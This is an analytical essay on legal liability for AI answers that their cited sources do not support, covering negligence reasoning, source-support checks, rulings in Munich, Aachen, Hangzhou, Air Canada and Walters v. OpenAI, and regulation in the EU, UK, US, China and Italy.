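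Some deletions would themselves be dangerous. If one of the 1.07 million lost claims were an allergy warning and its absence caused $1,000 of harm, that harm alone would exceed the $900 prevented in the first example. In the draft paper *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that measures to stop AI systems giving bad medical advice may create a separate liability for withholding information. Gringras also reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson asks about symptoms but give the full clinical picture to someone who claims to be a physician.

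Some of these costs fall on users instead of the provider, but they still belong in the formula. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

### Industry custom

A provider might argue that its competitors don't check every claim before showing it either. Hand dealt with a similar argument in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather warnings, but tug owners didn't generally supply radios. Hand found against the owners anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Strictly, he held that the tugs were unseaworthy, but American courts have long used the same reasoning in negligence cases.

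Source-support checks are on sale, as radios were, and Google has offered its users something similar. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reproduces Google's description of a double-check button in Gemini, which looked for web content resembling Gemini's statements. In that description, Google also warned that the content might contradict Gemini or be wrong itself. Google would find it hard to argue that nobody had thought of checking answers, but it could fairly argue that it had already found checks unreliable.

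The comparison with radios is imperfect. Other tugs had heard the forecasts and taken shelter, so the court had direct evidence that a radio would have helped. Automated checking also discards a fifth of the AI's output, a drawback radios didn't have.

Custom still counts as evidence. According to A&O Shearman's summary, English courts are likely to consider industry guidance, expert evidence and how a company selected and tested its model. Custom matters more for professionals such as doctors, whom courts compare with a reasonable body of their profession. If most providers adopted the check, a company without it would find the omission harder to defend, even though the formula would be the same.

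### Proving that a better design existed

The claimant has to identify what the provider should have done differently. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) suggests borrowing from product liability, where the claimant often points to a "reasonable alternative design". His best example is a program that checks whether each quotation in the output exists in the training data, and he argues that leaving this out might be negligent.

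*More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes further possible safeguards. Asked for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, ChatGPT named a real professor and described plagiarism allegations against him. When Volokh asked for more detail, it withdrew the allegations and apologized. Volokh therefore suggests that software could automatically recheck such statements, at least when they seem to accuse someone of misconduct. If quotation checks prove infeasible, another option is to stop the model from using quotation marks outside fiction.

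Volokh accepts that such claims can fail if the alternative is technically infeasible or unduly undermines the product's useful features. It would also help to know whether the company had considered the risk. He found no reference to libel, defamation or reputation in OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, though the report covered many other kinds of harmful content.

Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for AI errors, as it already does for some human ones. They would have the law treat providers as distributors of information if the providers warn users about the risk of errors and keep search records for a limited time to help people prove harm. Volokh himself also acknowledges the difficulty of having judges and juries without technical training decide which designs are feasible.

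These objections are persuasive for paraphrases, since even people disagree about whether a source supports the claim that a refit went "far over budget". They are much weaker for quotations, because ordinary software can check whether a quotation appears in the cited page. This check costs almost nothing and produces few false rejections, provided that it allows for punctuation and omitted words. It is easier for a retrieval-grounded system than under Volokh's original proposal, because the system has a few pages to search instead of its entire training data. Failing to check quotations is therefore the most convincing example of carelessness in this area.

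In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh distinguishes an AI system that accurately relays a credible source from one that produces a quotation found in no source. He says the first creates no duty to investigate, so his argument doesn't extend to sources that are themselves false.

### Proving causation

The claimant then has to prove that the check would probably have prevented the injury. On average, Hobbs and Hinson's system catches more than half of unsupported claims, which is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard. But it passed 50% by much less on one set of news summaries, where one of its component models caught less than half. The result could therefore depend on which checker the claimant says the provider should have used.

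Testing the actual sentence would give much better evidence than an average. A&O Shearman notes that experiments, including simulations with different guardrails, may help to prove causation in English courts. An expert could run the nut claim and the cited article through several checkers and report how many flagged the claim. This would work only if someone had kept the answer and the article as they were at the time. If the provider failed to keep them, the court might draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

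A flag prevents harm only if it changes what the reader does. If the provider had deleted the sentence about nuts, the customer might have asked the baker. If it had only added a small label, the provider could argue that she would have ignored it, as she ignored the general warning about mistakes. Her carelessness could reduce her damages, but *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Morgan, 2026) suggests that this is generally less likely for a non-commercial user.

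The Taskforce mentions that a claimant may not have to meet the "but for" test when several careless parties contribute to a single harm and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant may only need to show that a party contributed materially. This could matter when a careless website, a search engine and a shop all contributed to the same injury.

Ramakrishnan would make proof easier with a "malfunction doctrine". If a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. But he warns that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. A checker's log could have this effect because, besides helping the provider find errors, it gives a claimant's lawyer a list of sentences the provider had reason to doubt.

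### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want a broader duty than negligence provides. They are less worried about obvious fabrications than about "careless speech", meaning confident-sounding answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias and that people come to trust. One such answer may not injure anyone in particular, but they argue that millions of them could degrade science, education and public debate.

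They looked for an existing duty in European law and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors or public institutions. They therefore propose a new duty for providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, and to draw on plural and representative sources. The most promising legal route they found starts from a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

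The difficulty is deciding what counts as true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that removing every error before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which may not be possible. A public process for choosing sources could also give governments influence over the answers. In the United States, the duty would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has applied even to lies about military honours, as TechFreedom notes.

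A narrower duty not to misrepresent a cited page would avoid most of this, because a court would only have to check the answer against the page. But it would not cover most careless speech, since an answer can oversimplify a subject, or rely entirely on one unrepresentative source, and still match that source perfectly. Wachter and colleagues regard most technical fixes as partial for a similar reason. The harm they describe is also spread across a whole society, so there may be no individual with a loss large enough to sue over. A regulator would therefore be better placed than a negligence claimant to enforce the duty they propose.

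## Court rulings on AI answers their sources did not support

In most of the cases where courts have ruled on a false AI answer, a source-support check would probably have caught the error. The check would have protected the provider mainly by preventing the false statement from being shown, rather than by proving that the provider had been careful. The German rulings against Google didn't depend on fault. Courts in China and the US state of Georgia did consider fault, but both accepted precautions that fell short of such a check.

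### The Munich judgment

The German ruling that Schneier and Sanders describe is a judgment of 28 May 2026 by LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts. Two related publishers had asked for an interim injunction, a provisional ban that German courts can issue quickly.

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for a scam, a word that Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded more money from people who had already paid, changed its name to be harder to trace and was connected with two other companies. Six days later, the overview for the same search had new wording and a new allegation, that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold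 packages" after phone calls they couldn't remember.

Both overviews linked to a law firm's article warning about a scam. The article was about somebody else and didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a largely similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the system could distinguish the two.

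The publishers relied on the "personality right", which protects a company's business reputation under German law. A court can order anyone who interferes with this right to stop, whether or not they were at fault. LG München I banned eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

A source-support check would therefore not have been a defence, however good it was. A claim for damages, which the publishers had not made, would be different, because the German Civil Code generally allows damages for this kind of injury only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently.

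### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a search engine to act on ordinary search results only after someone has pointed out a specific and obvious violation. The court reasoned that a search engine can't examine the whole web, and that the internet would be unusable without search engines.

LG München I declined to apply this rule to AI Overviews. The overview had its own wording and structure, including an opening "Yes" and a list of recommended steps. Above all, it contained statements that appeared in none of the search results, including the connection between the publishers and the two companies. The court also considered overviews useful but not essential, because people can still navigate the web using a list of links.

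The court was also concerned that the publishers might have nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false statement.

Google argued that users can see the links and know they should check them. The court accepted that this might be true but didn't think it removed liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to open every link. This reasoning is a problem for any provider that regards its links as a safeguard.

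The court might still have treated the overview as Google's own statement even if every sentence had matched a linked page. The overview would still have been in Google's own words, and the court held that Google had adopted even customers' complaints by using them to formulate its own statements. A source-support check would have removed the court's strongest reason for treating the text as Google's, but not its other reasons.

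### Which of the Munich statements a check would have caught

In its defence, Google submitted reviews and forum posts by dissatisfied customers. Some statements in the overviews therefore had more support than others.

| Statement about the publishers | What the sources contained | Would a check have flagged it? | Did the court ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are connected with two other companies. | No linked page made the connection. | Yes | Yes |
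| They send bills after phone calls that never took place. | The linked article was about a different business. | Yes, if the checker compared the names | Yes |
| They lure customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. | Reviews complained about service and orders, but not about this. | Probably | Yes |
| They don't unlock paid content and can't be reached by phone. | Some anonymous reviews may have contained similar complaints. | Perhaps not | Yes |
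| They work with a certain debt collector. | The judgment doesn't settle this. | Unclear | No, because the publishers hadn't shown that it was false |

A checker could easily get the second statement wrong. A passage about "the company" and its Premium Gold packages would match the claim almost perfectly, and the name that ruled out the match might be in another paragraph that the checker didn't read.

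The case in the fourth row best shows the limits of source-support checking. A checker with access to the reviews might have passed these statements, but LG München I held that reviews by unknown users don't establish that a claim is true, partly because review sites don't verify them unless someone complains. Because the statements were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and it couldn't.

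The court added that Google hadn't shown that it, or its AI, had examined these statements in any way. Google could have answered that criticism with a log from a source-support check, but only in the most literal sense, because the log would have shown just that someone else had once written something similar.

### What the Munich court expected Google to check

LG München I reasoned that Google could examine the content of its overviews, at least by comparing them with the pages they were based on. This comes close to describing a source-support check. The court said this to explain why Google didn't qualify for the lenient rule for search results. It didn't order Google to install a checker or discuss how often checkers are wrong.

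The court then considered whether a duty to examine a statement might arise only after a complaint. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. But the court rejected the idea that Google need only react to obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, so it can find even less obvious errors.

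Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by a law firm, suggests that this passage may matter more to search engines than the question of whose statement an overview is. That seems right in practice, since a company can build a complaints procedure. But the court wrote only that such a limit might be worth considering, so the passage is not a safe harbour for a provider that waits for complaints before checking anything.

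Google announced an appeal on 12 June 2026, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The judgment could be enforced before the appeal was decided. In a statement to The Decoder, reported in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. According to the article, Google didn't explain how it distinguishes the two. Google may well be right that few overviews accuse a business of somebody else's fraud, but the underlying fault, a claim that no linked page supports, is much more common. Xu and colleagues found it in one claim in nine.

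### Berlin and Frankfurt

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) appeared to take the opposite view. A perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, when asked for cheap imitations of the company's branded perfumes, listed them and linked to their sellers. The court refused to grant the company an injunction under trademark and unfair competition law.

A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the court found that Google had not. An ordinary user understands that the AI summarizes search results, and the content depends on what other people have published. In the court's view, Google had only created the technical conditions for showing that content, and neither controlled it nor presented it as its own.

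A source-support check would have made no difference to this case. The perfume company objected to any mention of its brands, whatever the source, and didn't argue that the lists misreported the linked pages. Sellers of imitations do compare their products with famous perfumes, so a good checker would have passed the lists.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They applied different laws, and the perfume company had expressly said its case wasn't about whether Google had failed to act after learning of a violation. The facts also differed. The perfume company argued that the summaries were Google's own new content but pointed to nothing in them that was missing from the linked pages, whereas LG München I dealt with statements that nobody else had made. A provider whose answers stayed within their sources would have a better chance of persuading a court to follow the Berlin ruling.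 Still, the two courts disagree about what users expect from a search engine, and Grünecker considers the Berlin view closer to how AI search works in practice.

PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports an earlier case, in which a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' complaint about an overview on penis enlargement on 10 September 2025. The court found that the overview was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, though it thought Google could be liable under competition law for a false one. A checker that splits an answer into separate claims lacks that context, so it might flag a clumsy sentence that the next sentence corrects, or pass two accurate sentences that mislead when read together.

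### Aachen and the wrong professor

In an order dated 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The applicant, a doctor, had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August, a colleague told him what appeared in a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work.

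AI Mode's answer read like a news report. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), it contained false claims that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure settlement. The events concerned another former professor, and the newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources didn't contain the doctor's name.

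The doctor asked Google the same day to delete the text, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either. The court then banned three versions of the text, less than four weeks after the doctor had first heard of it. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the court did this without hearing Google first, so nobody had tested the doctor's account against Google's arguments. But the judges knew independently that the prosecution had involved someone else.

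The legal basis was the individual counterpart of the right in the Munich case, again without any need to prove fault. A source-support check should have caught the error, because a page that doesn't name the doctor can't support a claim that he has a criminal conviction. But an LLM judge might have missed it, because it may assume that an unnamed "former clinic director" in an article is the former clinic director named in the claim. Mahmoud and colleagues found that supplying something the source doesn't state was one of the most common mistakes.

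A much simpler program could have caught it reliably by searching the cited pages for the name of the person or company accused of wrongdoing, and holding the sentence back if the name wasn't there. This would also have stopped the allegation taken from the law firm's article in the Munich case. Like the quotation check that Volokh proposes, it costs almost nothing. It would sometimes block a correct sentence, for instance when a newspaper withholds a defendant's name and the model infers it, but a provider should be reluctant to publish such sentences anyway.

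### Checking after a complaint

The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the text. In the passage Pfitzer quotes, the court reasoned that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

This test is worse than the comparison that LG München I had in mind, because language models often retract claims when someone contradicts them. ChatGPT withdrew its plagiarism allegations against a law professor when Volokh merely asked for more detail, and it might have withdrawn true ones as readily. If Google deleted every statement its AI retracted after an objection, people could have mentions of their real convictions removed by denying them. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have given the doctor the same result on stronger evidence.

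Most of the objections to checking every answer are much weaker once someone has complained, because the provider has only one answer to examine. It can afford to have the best available judge read whole pages. Reading 50,000 tokens of source text with Gemini 4 Argon would cost 20 cents at list price, and half an hour of a person's time at $40 an hour would cost $20. Delay hardly matters, and a false rejection removes only one disputed sentence. A provider would find it hard to explain why it didn't do this much.

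A statement may match its source and still be false. In the Munich case, for example, the false complaints may have come from anonymous reviews. A provider that only compared the answer with its sources would then reject a justified objection. It also has to consider any evidence the person objecting sends, such as the sworn statements that both German courts accepted.

The same falsehood can also return in different words. AI Mode produced similar texts about the doctor when someone added other search terms. In Munich, Google argued that the disputed overviews no longer appeared, but the court wasn't satisfied, because Google couldn't rule out that they would return and hadn't signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Deleting one answer is therefore not enough. The provider has to keep a record of the false claim and compare new answers about that person with it. This resembles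 a source-support check in reverse, since the system holds back a sentence if it matches the record.

### Hangzhou and the wrong campus

Chinese courts have been more lenient about ordinary inaccuracies. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, summarizes one such case. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. When the user objected, the app repeated the error, offered ¥100,000 (about $14,000) if the answer proved wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

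The user did so, and in January 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It held that the offer didn't bind the company, because an AI system can't make a legally effective promise on its provider's behalf. It also classified generative AI as a service, not a product, so strict product liability didn't apply and the user had to prove fault. Neither side appealed.

An error alone doesn't prove fault under this approach. The court looked at the provider's conduct. According to Liang, reasonable technical safeguards such as retrieval-augmented generation have helped providers win cases in China, as have conspicuous, repeated warnings and working controls such as filters and takedown procedures.

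Retrieval is a lower standard than checking, since a system can fetch pages and still make claims they don't support. If retrieval counts as reasonable care, a Chinese provider that also checked its answers against the sources would have stronger evidence of care than the law seems to require, so it has little legal reason to pay for such checks. Courts may come to expect them as they become common, though, since Liang expects Chinese courts to keep deciding case by case which measures are reasonable.

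A check might not have caught the wrong address. It would have if the app had fetched a university page with the right one, but not if the app had relied on an outdated page. The user's objection was a reason to doubt the answer and a second chance to check it.

### Air Canada's chatbot and the page it linked

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the clearest case of an error that a source-support check would have caught, because the chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel.

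Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction afterwards and didn't get it. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won CA$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so the airline's care did matter. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page, because he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. LG München I later gave much the same answer to Google's argument about links.

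A source-support check suits a company's own chatbot better than it suits a search engine. The airline's page was the policy itself, so a claim that matched it would have been true as well as supported. Matching a page found on the web seldom guarantees that. The chatbot's error also directly contradicted the page, and checkers tend to miss direct contradictions least.

The decision is less helpful on what reasonable care requires. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked or what it had done to prevent mistakes, so the tribunal had no precautions to assess. An airline that had checked its chatbot's answers and kept the results could at least have offered them as evidence of care. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The conversation also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

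### Walters and the missing standard

In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia trial court did ask what a careful provider would have done, and found that the claimant hadn't said. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and received accurate summaries. He then entered a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The real complaint didn't mention Walters.

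Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. On negligence, the court asked what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and Walters had offered no evidence about this. His lawyer argued instead that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that invents false statements about people. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable merely for operating a product that can make mistakes, which would amount to strict liability.

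OpenAI's expert, by contrast, testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The court accepted this testimony, together with OpenAI's repeated warnings to users, as evidence of reasonable care.

This reasoning leaves room for a better-prepared claimant. Walters's lawyer criticized the release of ChatGPT as a whole, but a later claimant could argue that the provider should have run a source-support check, and cite the checks' prices, their error rates and the companies that sell them. The provider would then have to explain why it hadn't used one, and general evidence that it was ahead of its competitors might no longer be enough. The reasoning would also help a provider that did run a check, because the court was willing to find that a provider had taken reasonable care even though its efforts hadn't prevented the error.

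ChatGPT hadn't fetched the complaint, so a checker would have had nothing to compare with the summary. It would have flagged the summary only if OpenAI had set it to treat a missing source as a failure, in which case every sentence would have failed. Many systems check only answers that come with retrieved text, and they would have left this summary unchecked.

The ruling is a weak precedent on negligence, because the court had other reasons to decide for OpenAI. Riehl hadn't believed the summary, and he established within about an hour and a half that it was false. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove more than carelessness, and he admitted suffering no actual loss. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. By contrast, the Munich publishers had complained about a text that anyone could find and that contained nothing to suggest it might be wrong.

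### American cases without a ruling on the merits

American courts have had few other chances to consider these questions. Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had combined his biography with the criminal record of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. In 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it never decided whether Microsoft was liable.

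Bing's mistake would be hard for a checker to catch. Each half of the summary was accurate about a different person and had a page to support it. The error came from joining the halves with "However" and using only the surname in the second sentence. A strict checker could detect the mismatch if the splitter carried the full name over from the first sentence, because the page about the conviction gave a different full name. Both halves would pass if the splitter left the name as "Battle". A program that searched the page for the surname would also have missed the error.

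Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says that no such lawsuit existed, that none of the linked pages reported one, and that customers cancelled contracts because of the claim. If those allegations are accurate, the case resembles the one in Munich, and an automated source-support check would probably have flagged the claim. Unlike the Munich publishers, Wolf River is seeking damages, of at least $110 million, so a court that reached the merits would probably have to consider how careful Google had been.

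The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its models generated statements accusing him of sexual assault and other crimes, and that they cited news articles that don't exist. A checker would catch an invented article when it tried to open the link. His earlier suit against Meta over similar statements by its chatbot settled in August 2025, without a ruling on what Meta should have done.

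Part of Starbuck's complaint concerns Gemma, a model that developers can download and run on their own computers. When they do, Google never sees the answers, so only the developer could check them.

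## What regulators require and how a minimum rule could be written

None of the main rules on AI in the United States, the European Union, the UK or China requires a provider to run a source-support check. The closest are voluntary American guidance and a British order that applies only to Google. A minimum rule would have to specify what to measure, who measures it and what happens to a provider that fails.

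### Accuracy rules in America, Europe and China

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests something close to this check in its Generative AI Profile, written by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues as a companion to NIST's voluntary risk framework. The profile suggests reviewing and verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both in testing before release and in later monitoring. It also suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and making them part of the decision to release, an action that also appears in a compliance document from the Secure Controls Framework.

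A company that did both would have something like a source-support check with a pass mark, but it would choose the method and the mark itself. A company that ignores the profile breaks no rule, though a claimant could still cite the profile in a negligence case as evidence of what careful companies do.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their developers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. A general search summary isn't normally in that class, even when the question is medical. The Act's transparency rules cover more systems, but they deal with telling people that they are using AI, so a correctly labelled answer can still misreport its source.

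The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google, must assess the risks their services pose to public health and fundamental rights, among other things. They must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The Act doesn't mention source-support checks, but a regulator could decide that AI summaries of medical pages need them.

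China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required the content to be true and accurate. The final text requires effort instead of a result, which fits the Hangzhou court's later decision that a wrong campus address didn't prove fault. Providers must also set up a way to complain and publish how long they take to respond.

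### Britain's order on attribution

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the others, though only for one company. Its June 2026 *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must also publish an explanation of how it does this and how it ensures and measures the "factuality" of these features. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the order, according to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

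Accurate attribution could mean only that the link leads to the right publisher, or it could mean that the linked page contains what the answer attributes to it. Under the second meaning, a source-support check would be an obvious reasonable step. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* don't settle which meaning applies, but they list what Google should explain, including how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions, how publishers can identify mistakes and how it deals with factual errors.

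The CMA originally proposed that Google also disclose factuality metrics. Google objected that they would reveal sensitive information to its rivals and would help only publishers trying to game its systems. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA's final decision, explains that the CMA dropped the idea because nobody could compare Google's error rate with anyone else's if only Google had to publish one, and because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services.

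That reasoning is fair as competition policy, but the public gets only a description of Google's methods, with no number to judge them by. Google could comply with this part of the order even if its check is weak, as long as it describes the check truthfully.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for wrong attributions, because Google might have to act on complaints from a significant share of several billion websites. It noted that Google already has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and that unhappy publishers can now withdraw their pages from AI answers. The option to withdraw pages doesn't help someone like the doctor in the Aachen case, who didn't own the newspaper articles that AI Mode linked to and wasn't named in them.

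### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defective product whether or not they were at fault. Software now counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud and costs nothing, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

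Older products stay under the previous directive from 1985. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as essentially new, so parties may dispute whether changing the model turns an old search feature into a new product.

A bigger uncertainty is whether an AI answer counts as a product, because information does not. The directive's preamble excludes the contents of files such as e-books. An AI answer is information, but software produced it, and the text leaves unclear which of these facts determines whether the directive applies. In VI v Krone (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper column advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

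An AI answer that accurately repeated that column would be hard to distinguish from it. If the column had been right and the AI system had changed the minutes to hours, a court could more easily call this a defect in the software. The directive might then cover roughly the same errors that a source-support check can catch, although no court has decided this.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. The customer who ate a loaf with nuts in it would be covered if the answer counts as a product, but Hall's Bakery could not claim for sales lost after an answer wrongly reported that it had closed. The directive doesn't cover reputational harm either, so it wouldn't have helped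 the Munich publishers.

Running a check is no defence here, and nor is a warning, since the preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The check could still affect the outcome in several ways:

- **What people may expect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If most AI answers on health had been checked, an unchecked one would look worse, although the existence of a better product isn't enough by itself.
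- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can demand the provider's relevant records. If the provider fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective. A checker's log would be an obvious thing to ask for.
- **Undiscoverable defects.** In most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult if a checker on sale flags the sentence.
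- **Breach of a safety rule.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a law required checks on health answers, leaving one out could trigger this presumption.

Companies that sell checkers may themselves be liable. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product.

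### Pieces and its error rate

Two regulators have already acted on companies' claims about AI errors. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's investigation found that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals (press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

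Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its system picked summaries at random, and that an AI model compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries.

This is a source-support check, with the patient's record as the source. But the physician saw only what the model flagged, so the count would leave out any error the model missed. Even if Pieces had found no severe errors, it would have needed about 300,000 fully reviewed summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, as claimed.

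Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. It was not fined, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024).

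The case was about advertising, so the settlement didn't set an accuracy level or require a check. A competitor that used the same software but didn't advertise an error rate would have had no figure to justify. If the law penalizes companies only for publishing false error rates, they have a reason not to publish any.

### DeepSeek and its warnings

The Italian competition authority, AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in April 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot might make things up. At the time, the chatbot displayed the note "Generated by AI, for reference only" in English, even to people who wrote in Italian. DeepSeek argued that nobody can eliminate hallucinations and that it met its duty of diligence through better training data and retrieval (AGCM, 2025).

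AGCM closed the case in December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised changes. DeepSeek would put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, add another to answers on medical, legal and financial topics, and translate its terms of use. It also promised technical work to reduce hallucinations. AGCM welcomed this but considered the better warnings sufficient by themselves.

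DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out these measures, but it doesn't have to show that its error rate fell (PPC Land, *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, 2026). AGCM later accepted similar promises about warnings from the French company Mistral and the chatbot service Nova AI. If any of the three breaks its promises, AGCM can reopen the case and fine it €10,000 to €10 million.

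In the same case, Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek works as an AI search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only when the user switches the function on, and sometimes not even then. This reply is reasonable for a chatbot that has uses other than search, but it wouldn't work for AI Overviews, which appear inside a search engine that the Act already covers.

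### Three possible rules

A warning leaves readers to check the answer, and a disclosure rule affects only companies that publish a number. A minimum rule could instead require a check before the answer appears, require one after a complaint, or reward providers whose answers contain few unsupported claims. The third option would be a safe harbour, which protects a provider from liability if it has taken specified steps. The table gives a possible version of each.

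| | Check before display | Recheck after notice | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claims about medicines, allergies and emergencies, and accusations against named people or businesses | Any statement that someone identifies as false and harmful | Providers that apply for it |
| What is measured | High-risk claims that went unchecked, unsupported ones that passed, and supported ones withheld | Time taken, wrong decisions, and false claims that came back | Unsupported claims as a share of all claims shown, by subject |
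| Test set | Hidden sample of the provider's own claims, labelled by experts for the regulator | Random sample of closed complaints, plus test complaints about true statements | Fresh sample of live answers, labelled for the regulator |
| Auditor | A firm that the regulator chooses and providers fund through a levy | The regulator or an ombudsman | The same kind of firm as for the first rule |
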